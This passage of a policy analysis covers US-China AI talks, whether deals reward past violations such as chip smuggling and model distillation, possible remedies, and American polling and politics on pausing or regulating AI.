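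The reports on Shenzhen from VOA, KJZZ and The Straits Times quote no chip seller, congressional hawk or safety campaigner on the AI understandings, so these groups' likely views can only be inferred loosely from what they have said on related questions. Hawks have little to fear from a channel that leaves American labs free to develop AI as fast as they can, but they might object if the two sides start to share methods for testing models, because those methods could help China improve its own models. Chip sellers have much more at stake in the licensing rules than in either understanding.

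For people concerned about AI safety, the talks reduce the risk of a misunderstanding but leave the AI race unchanged. A few days after the summit, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, not to the talks, but her demands show how far the two presidents were from what some advocates want.

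### The meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. About two weeks beforehand, Trump said that Xi would attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). As of early December, the meeting had not yet taken place.

The G20 was unlikely to agree on limits. Patrick (2026) reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States, as host, had cut back the agenda by July. It had also asked the group not to govern AI. A private meeting between the two presidents was more promising. They could make real progress without limiting any lab by defining an incident, naming the offices that would respond on the channel, and writing down what Bessent says they agreed about war.

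## The charge that a deal rewards past violations

If Trump and Xi write down an agreement in Miami, critics will probably repeat what they said about the nuclear deals with North Korea, India and Iran, that it rewards a rule-breaker for agreeing to behave. The charge combines three complaints: the violator gains from the deal, others learn that violations are rewarded, and those who kept the rules get nothing for it. A deal can be open to one complaint but not another. The India deal, for example, was unfair to countries that had given up the bomb, but none of them copied India.

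A violator's gain is easier to accept if the deal also leaves everyone else better off than they would be without it. Whether others will copy the violator depends on what they expect to gain by it. The charge of unfairness is harder to answer, because a country or company that gave something up to obey a rule has grounds for complaint even if nobody ever cheats again.

### When a settlement invites violations

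Suppose a party immediately gains 2 by breaking a rule. Inspectors catch it with probability 0.6, and the penalty if caught is 5, so the expected penalty is 3. The party would lose 1 on average, so it complies.

Now suppose the party also sees a 50% chance that the other side will later offer it a settlement worth 4. This adds 2 to the expected gain from violating, bringing it to 4. The expected penalty is still 3, so the party violates, even though the inspections and the penalty haven't changed. If the settlement is worth S, the party complies only when 2 + 0.5S is less than 3, so S must be below 2.

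A government could therefore announce that it will never make concessions worth 2 or more. But once the violation has happened, a government that would lose 10 without a deal is 6 better off conceding 4 to get one. A violator that can foresee this won't believe the announcement.

A deal can also harm the government by teaching others that violations are rewarded. If each further violation reduces the government's payoff by 3, the deal is worth making unless it encourages more than two of them. Few countries can build frontier AI, so few could copy a violator, but many more companies and smugglers could.

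| Situation | Value of violating, after the expected penalty | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|
| No settlement | −1 | 0 |
| 50% chance of a settlement worth 4 | +1 | 0 |
| 50% chance of a settlement worth 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 50% chance of an amnesty and nothing else | +0.5 | 0 |
| 50% chance of a settlement worth 4 for everyone, including those who complied | +1 | 2 |

In this invented example, an amnesty cuts the expected penalty from 3 to 1.5, which makes violation worthwhile even if the amnesty comes with no other benefit. Offering the same settlement to those who complied removes the incentive to cheat, but the government then has to pay more people. Nobody has measured the real values for AI.

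### Smuggled chips

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the men allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million went to China. The FBI said they set up fake equipment to pass audits. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its policies.

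EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes similar methods across five prosecutions, including relabelled goods and companies that looked legitimate. In another set of charges, from November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of exporting hundreds of Nvidia processors through a front company, Janford Realtor. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) quotes Nvidia's response that data centres are so complex that smuggling is difficult and risky, and that it doesn't support or repair restricted products.

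The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes the problem more seriously. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine the chip controls. It adds that earlier smuggling of American technology to China rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

Penalties can take a long time, as the case of the Singapore company Megaspeed shows. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts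 American exports to listed companies, until November 2026.

Jensen Huang, who returned as Nvidia's chief executive 11 days after resigning, told Congress in early December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports his testimony but also claims that $10 billion worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese competitors and the Chinese military. That is about twenty times the amount in the Super Micro indictment, so the true scale is very uncertain.

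Most of these penalties fall on middlemen. A Chinese lab that uses smuggled chips faces a much smaller expected penalty than the people who ship them, and its government faces almost none. If so, the incentive to smuggle existed before anyone proposed a deal. Better enforcement would reduce it more than refusing to negotiate would.

### Distillation

American accusations about distillation grew through 2026. Early in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and other Chinese companies had trained models on the outputs of American ones without permission (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In April, a White House memo made a similar accusation, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*).

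On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory naming six companies. The agencies allege that from late 2024 these companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models, using fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid who was sending the queries. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

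China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Global Times objects in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory did give unusual detail about which models each company had allegedly copied, but that detail does not prove the copying took place.

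Chinese researchers' own papers are better evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. But the researchers published their methods openly, so the papers don't prove the agencies' main claim of a covert campaign.

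Distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, so a company that does it without permission may be breaking a contract. The American government argues that the largest campaigns amount to theft. It is unclear how much China gains. An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

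So far the American government has mostly threatened penalties. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and recommended penalizing illicit extraction. The committee also found that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

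These allegations differ from the North Korean case because North Korea broke a treaty it had signed, whereas China never agreed to American export controls or to OpenAI's terms of use. American officials may see a deal as forgiving Chinese companies, while Chinese officials would say the companies had done nothing that required forgiveness.

### The H20 and H200 licences

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. It reversed the ban in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in return for licences. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful, for a 25% share. A rule in January 2026 capped exports of each chip at half of that chip's American sales. According to CNAS (2026),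 the cap could still allow China to buy almost 900,000 H200s or equivalent chips.

Critics called both decisions concessions. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, warned in August 2025 against setting a precedent. His Democratic counterpart, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said the deal showed China and America's allies that "American national security principles are negotiable for the right fee" (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). The China commentator Bill Bishop called the H200 decision "just a gift to nvidia and China, not getting anything in return" (quoted in Carroll, 2025, *Trump's Nvidia move could help China win the AI war, analysts say*).

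The timing also looked bad because, on the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed a case against an alleged smuggling ring that had shipped the same chip to China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, noted the coincidence. Its *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) called the sales a concession that set a harmful precedent for future negotiations.

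The administration had several answers. Officials said they needed the wider trade agreements of 2025 to get China to loosen its controls on rare earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers use. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", and Bessent didn't want Chinese technology to become the world standard. Trump stressed that the Commerce Department would vet H200 buyers and that Nvidia's newest chips would stay off the Chinese market. Nvidia called the arrangement a "thoughtful balance".

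Some outside analysts agreed. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that sales to China take revenue from Chinese chipmakers and help pay for American research. It opposed the 25% fee on these sales because it makes American chips less competitive.

China has been slow to accept the chips that critics call a reward. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China apparently didn't want them because it wanted "semiconductor independence" (Commersant's *China to limit access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump export approval*). By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. FDD (2026) wrote in July that Beijing had reportedly allowed Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance to buy H200s. Nvidia has since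 said it halted the shipments.

According to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, legal sales would probably not end smuggling, because smugglers could switch to the newer chips that remain banned.

The licences are weak evidence that the United States rewards smuggling, and better evidence that it rewards pressure. China's bargaining power in 2025 came from rare earths, and nothing in the public record suggests that Washington approved the chips because smugglers were already delivering them. In the Council on Foreign Relations collection *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu writes that China learns that the United States will back down "under pressure or for expedience", which weakens any controls it imposes later.

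By contrast, the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad tightened controls, and Moolenaar praised it for showing China that America was serious about closing loopholes (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Congress may go further. A revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. A permanent ban would make a refusal to reward past violations more believable, because a president can't offer chips that the law forbids him to sell. It would also remove one of the most valuable things he could trade for a Chinese limit on AI development.

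The complaint about unfairness is strongest on behalf of American allies. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) notes that Washington had spent years persuading the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict their own sales and risk China's anger. Washington then sold licences for chips it had recently called a security risk. Chatham House expects those governments to be harder to persuade next time.

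### Whether labs gain from their own accidents

Among American labs, the equivalent of a violation is carelessness. No lab would plan an attack like the one on Hugging Face to win favours from the government, but a lab might spend less on containment if it expected an accident to have few consequences for it. Labs would have less reason to be careful if the political response to an accident were to let them police themselves and coordinate.

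That argument is an inference from the numerical example. Critics of the antitrust exemption, such as FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, have mostly made the broader accusation that the leading labs use fear of AI to protect their position, not that they profit from a particular attack.

The White House Accord is a poor example of a deal that rewards past violations, because its terms did not excuse any of them. The FTC kept investigating the incidents, and injured companies can still sue. The labs may have gained some goodwill and a delay in binding rules, but the value of both is hard to estimate.

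An antitrust exemption would be worth more. If it covered only a slowdown that reduced the labs' profits, it would merely let them accept a burden, but if it also let them spend less on research while keeping their prices up, they would benefit at their customers' expense. Either way, every participating lab would get the exemption, so OpenAI would gain no advantage over more careful rivals from its agents' behaviour. Smaller companies and customers outside the agreement would have more reason to complain than those rivals.

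A freeze raises a different problem because it can keep the leading lab ahead. Karpf saw this problem in Anthropic's proposal. Suppose one lab has reached a capability of 100 by skipping safety tests, while a careful rival is at 80. Without limits, each could add 30 in the next year.

| Rule for the next year | Hasty lab | Careful lab | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 130 | 110 | 20 |
| Freeze | 100 | 80 | 20 |
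| Each may add 10 | 110 | 90 | 20 |
| Nobody may pass 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

A freeze or an equal limit on the speed of development preserves the lead of a lab that rushed ahead, while a common ceiling on capabilities removes that lead by letting other labs catch up. Amodei's waiting period limits speed, while his capability thresholds would act as a ceiling until a lab had the required safeguards. Critics who say that pacing protects the leaders therefore have a stronger case against the waiting period than against the thresholds.

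### Remedies

**Disclosure as a condition of entry.** A deal could withhold its benefits from a party until that party declared its past conduct, a step that the 1994 deal with North Korea postponed. China could list all its advanced chips, however it obtained them, which would help inspectors find hidden sites without requiring an admission of guilt. But American prosecutors might use the list to trace smuggled chips, so the chips' owners would want an amnesty, which can itself reward violations. Labs would similarly fear that plaintiffs would use their incident reports against them.

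**Staged benefits.** Suppose the settlement worth 4 arrives in four equal parts, each after an inspection. A violator that expects to cheat again and lose the last two parts counts on only 2, so it expects no net gain from the original violation. A violator that intends to keep the deal still collects all 4, so staging does more to prevent new cheating than to remove the reward for old cheating. Staging also requires a clear test for releasing each part. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that Washington has yet to decide what end state its chip controls should produce, so it would struggle to say what China must do to earn the next shipment.

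Snapback, or restoring the old penalties after a breach, works only for benefits that a government can take back. The United States could stop new chip shipments, but it couldn't recover the chips it had already sent or the models China had trained on them. Snapback would suit an antitrust exemption better, because a lab that broke the terms could lose its protection at once and face triple damages for any later coordination.

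**Negotiators could keep penalties separate from the deal.** Prosecutors would continue their smuggling cases and the FTC its investigation, whatever the negotiators agreed. This would keep the expected penalty at 3 in the example, although a settlement worth more than 2 would still reward the violation. Bessent's threat of sanctions for distillation could link penalties to the deal if he later withdrew it in exchange for something else. The main risk is that China would treat a new prosecution or sanction as a hostile act and leave the talks.

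If every party has the same limit, none keeps an advantage merely because it moved faster before signing. A common limit also allows more labs to reach the highest permitted level, so inspectors would have a larger number of dangerous models to watch. It would also allow China to catch up with the United States.

The reactions below are inferences from what each audience has said about related proposals.

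| Remedy | Safety-minded | Commercial | Hawkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Satisfied, since it exposes hidden risks | Offended by the threat to trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits | Satisfied only if inspectors can check it |
| **Staged benefits** | Satisfied | Chip sellers offended by uncertain orders | Satisfied if the early stages are small |
| **Snapback** | Satisfied if it works quickly | Offended by the risk of sudden losses | Satisfied in principle, but doubtful that Washington would use it |
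| **Separate penalties** | Divided, since they deter carelessness but could end talks | Labs pleased by action on distillation and offended by action against themselves | Satisfied |
| **Common ceiling** | Satisfied if it is low enough | Smaller labs satisfied, leaders offended | Offended by the loss of the American lead |

None of these remedies rewards anyone for having kept the rules. To answer that complaint, Washington could offer priority for new chips to allies that enforced its chip controls, or give careful labs quicker approval for their next models. A benefit as large as the violator's settlement would also remove the incentive to cheat, as in the last row of the first table. Rewarding compliance as well would cost more than a deal with the violator alone, and taxpayers or customers would have to bear that cost.

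## What voters and politicians say about limits on AI

Several of these remedies would need money or laws from Congress, whose members answer to voters. Most American voters have wanted AI to slow down for years. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

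Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, gave adults four options. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 5% wanted them to go faster. The two questions differ, but the results suggest that opinion about the speed of AI development barely changed in three years, even though the technology changed enormously.

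### Pause, slow down or regulate

Support for a pause depends heavily on what other options the poll offers. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight told respondents that some experts wanted a temporary halt to work on AI that does better than people at most tasks, to last until stricter rules were in force. When this was the only proposal presented, 67% were in favour.

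In a September 2026 Politico poll, 48% chose pausing AI development over continuing it, according to The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Public First, the London research firm behind the poll, is not the American political group of the same name. In a Quinnipiac poll that also offered a slowdown, only 30% chose to stop.

Many people who say yes to a pause would probably be content with a slowdown, and this explains that drop better than a real change of mind, though some people may have changed theirs. The two later polls followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which should have made a pause more popular. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

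*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban, and a temporary ban to no rules. Amodei's five principles are therefore closer to what most voters want than the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed. But "mandatory standards" are easy to support because the phrase doesn't specify how strict they would be or what they would cost. AIPI campaigns for regulation, but Quinnipiac, which doesn't, found 86% in favour of independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

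| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms people | 67% for, 16% against |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, same poll | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no rules | 63% ban, 17% no rules |
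| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Stop, slow down, keep pace or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% think nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This figure combines people who would allow development after such proof with people who want a permanent ban, so it doesn't show how many would support the ban proposed in Congress.

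### When the question mentions China

In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% also said it was important to keep competing with China. Since 77% wanted to slow down or stop, at least 46% wanted both. CBS News found the same combination, with most people saying that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both wishes can be met only if the American lead is large or China slows down too. Taken literally, these voters want something closer to an agreement with China than to a pause by American labs alone.

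Pollsters who make people choose between AI safety and staying ahead of rival countries usually make one option more attractive. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey in which 1,001 registered voters chose between a careful approach to managing risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, but the question didn't mention that the United States might lose its lead as a result.

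In September 2026, YouGov asked 1,000 registered voters about cooperating with China on AI. The poll was for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media, a communications group. China Review News reported that 85% would rather work with China to reduce AI risks than win the race as soon as possible. Respondents did not have to give anything up for that cooperation.

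Support for limits is weaker when the question mentions that China could develop AI faster as a result. A Politico poll in May asked voters to choose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China then develops it faster, and beating China, even with fewer safeguards. According to *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that a majority of voters overall still preferred stricter rules, even at the risk of losing the lead.

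The clearest measure of how concern about China affects opinion on AI comes from a poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project. The project asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, still a minority. The poll had no comparison group, so the effect of considering China can't be separated from the effect of being asked twice.

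The same project found that 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, don't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international limit on AI. But in the YouGov poll, 82% wanted the United States and China to agree on safety rules against engineered pathogens. People who want rules but distrust the other side presumably want inspections, though neither poll seems to have included a question about this.

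CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways, and that hope for medical breakthroughs is one reason so few people want to stop AI development. These correlations can't show how many supporters of a slowdown would change their minds if it delayed a cancer drug by two years.

### What survey experiments have tested

An experiment would be more informative than another poll, because randomly assigning people different versions of a question isolates the effect of the wording. No published experiment appears to have tested responses to a realistic AI agreement, with a stated limit, a drawback and a way to catch cheating.

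*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment, the right method for this question, in seven countries including China. Respondents compare policy packages whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. But the packages are designs for regulating AI within a country, and a deal with a rival is much more complicated. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found that Americans who rated US dominance in AI as very important still preferred to have AI overseen by multinational bodies and public-private partnerships. In an older experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Centre for the Governance of AI tested messages about an arms race and concluded that warnings about such a race need to explain the policy trade-offs.

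The closest polling evidence on support for an AI treaty concerns weapons. In August 2025, a University of Maryland survey gave respondents arguments for and against banning lethal autonomous weapons, including the argument that enemies might gain the upper hand. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) hardly differed. This suggests that most people can still support a limit after hearing the case against it. The result may not apply to limits on frontier AI in general, because many people use chatbots every week, while most have never used an autonomous weapon.

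A better experiment would describe one agreement, say a 90-day wait before labs use a new model for research, to four groups of 500 people. One group would learn only about the wait. Each other group would also learn either that inspectors would check Chinese labs, that China might overtake the United States anyway, or that Washington would ease its chip controls in return. A difference of more than about six points between two groups would probably not be due to chance. The president's reputation might matter as much as the terms, given the 23-point gap between hawkish and dovish presidents in the experiment about gestures to China.

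### Parties, experts and other countries

Democrats worry more than Republicans about the speed of AI development, but the gap is smaller on safety. In an AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In Politico's September poll, 58% of people who voted for the Democratic candidate in 2024 and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted the same month, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritised safety over innovation.

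In that poll 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy. Many of them might accept a slowdown if he proposed one. AP-NORC found that 67% of all adults disapproved of his handling of AI, though few thought either party would handle it better.

In surveys that Pew published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, but more than half of each group worried that government would regulate AI too little.

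After the 2023 poll, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark remarked on the gap between elite and popular opinion. The heads of several labs have since moved closer to the public's view, but 74% of respondents told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People in Washington who emphasise the race with China may also be out of step with the public. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that only 43% of Americans considered US leadership in AI extremely or very important, although RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported a majority using different wording.

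Public opinion in Britain looks similar to that in the United States. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI supports such a ban, and the poll question did not include any drawbacks of one.

Good evidence from China is scarcer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* and *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) both include Chinese respondents, but the second is about military AI. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries for it in January 2026. Online samples in China tend to over-represent educated people in cities. Respondents may also avoid contradicting the government, so a question about an AI treaty could measure how well they know the official position. Chinese polls are more useful for comparing two versions of a question than for estimating how many people support a deal. The Chinese government also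 doesn't need public approval to sign one.

### Did AI decide any votes?

AI was unpopular by the midterms on 3 November. An NBC News poll reported in March found that 26% of registered voters viewed it favourably, a lower rating than anything else in the survey except Iran (The Washington Times, 2026). On election day, two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

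It is harder to tell whether this changed any votes. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Such a question overstates an issue's importance, because people can call any number of issues a major factor. Days before the election, HR NEWS (2026) wrote in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters still didn't rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

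The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, which affect voters' lives more directly. About 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Their supporters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure (Landes 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*), so a vote for one of these measures doesn't necessarily reflect a view on superintelligence.

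Two networks of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) fought over AI policy in the midterms.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| **Backers include** | Anthropic and Amodei | Andreessen Horowitz's founders and Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| **Spending** | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
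| **Candidates elected** | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| **Largest fight** | $15 million for Alex Bores, who lost | $8 million against Bores |

The win rates, which come from NDTV Profit, are weak evidence of which side voters preferred, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. He said the money spent on the race "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

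After the primaries, both networks mostly withdrew. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal spending records and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, while only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Brockman had backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million in September, but the group still reported $34 million in cash. It would probably have spent more of that money if it had expected its support to help candidates.

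Leading the Future's biggest late bet failed when Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. The group and a closely linked one had spent more than $4 million backing her. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

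Graham might have lost without any AI money, because Republicans lost across the country and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winning Democrats in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on unease about data centres. This may have won them votes, but one can't separate those votes from the national swing.

The results show that politicians can regulate AI and still win elections. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, both won seats in the House. But Bores's defeat remains the industry's best warning to other politicians who want to regulate AI.

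### Where the politicians stand

Most politicians who want a pause are progressive Democrats. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Representative Ansari was among the first sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill, and that after the election she wanted its main measures at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Other ambitious Democrats have been more cautious. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, for example, published a plan to regulate AI.

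Some Republicans distrust the labs as much as Sanders does. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release. Hawley's position is closer to Amodei's second principle than to a pause, but the bill would give the government a veto that the White House Accord lacks.

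*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz of Texas as saying that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation" and not to copy European rules. The article argues that officials and companies invoke national security in this way to avoid regulation. That may be true of some of them, but someone sincerely worried about China could make the same argument.

| Position | Examples | What they would accept |
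|---|---|---|
| **Pause or ban** | Sanders, Casar, Ansari | Development resumes under a new federal agency, without superintelligence |
| **Control the labs** | Hawley, Blumenthal | Compulsory testing before release |
| **Win the race** | Cruz | Light rules that don't slow American companies |
| **Restrict China's chips** | Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi | Tighter export controls |

Party affiliation does not reliably predict these positions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although Cruz had championed the block. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September 2026 to speed up AI oversight bills. Leading the Future has a committee for each party and spent over $300,000 in the primaries on Jared Moskowitz, a Florida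 Democrat. Public First helped Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger.

Some politicians who want to pause AI development also support export controls on chips. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar want both international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Moolenaar supports the controls as a way to stay ahead of China, so he and the bill's sponsors would disagree if Beijing offered to slow down in exchange for chips.

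Trump has become more willing to say that AI needs some control, but he has not supported a binding limit on American labs. In June he ordered a voluntary process for labs to share models with the government before release. By mid-September he was calling himself the only guardrail AI needed, yet within ten days he had announced an AI Force and a federal AI "czar". In November he spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi.

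To pass a pause over Trump's objection, Democrats in the new Congress would need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and then two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. They can't reach either number in the Senate without Republicans, so the terms would depend on people like Hawley, who have asked for tests rather than a pause.
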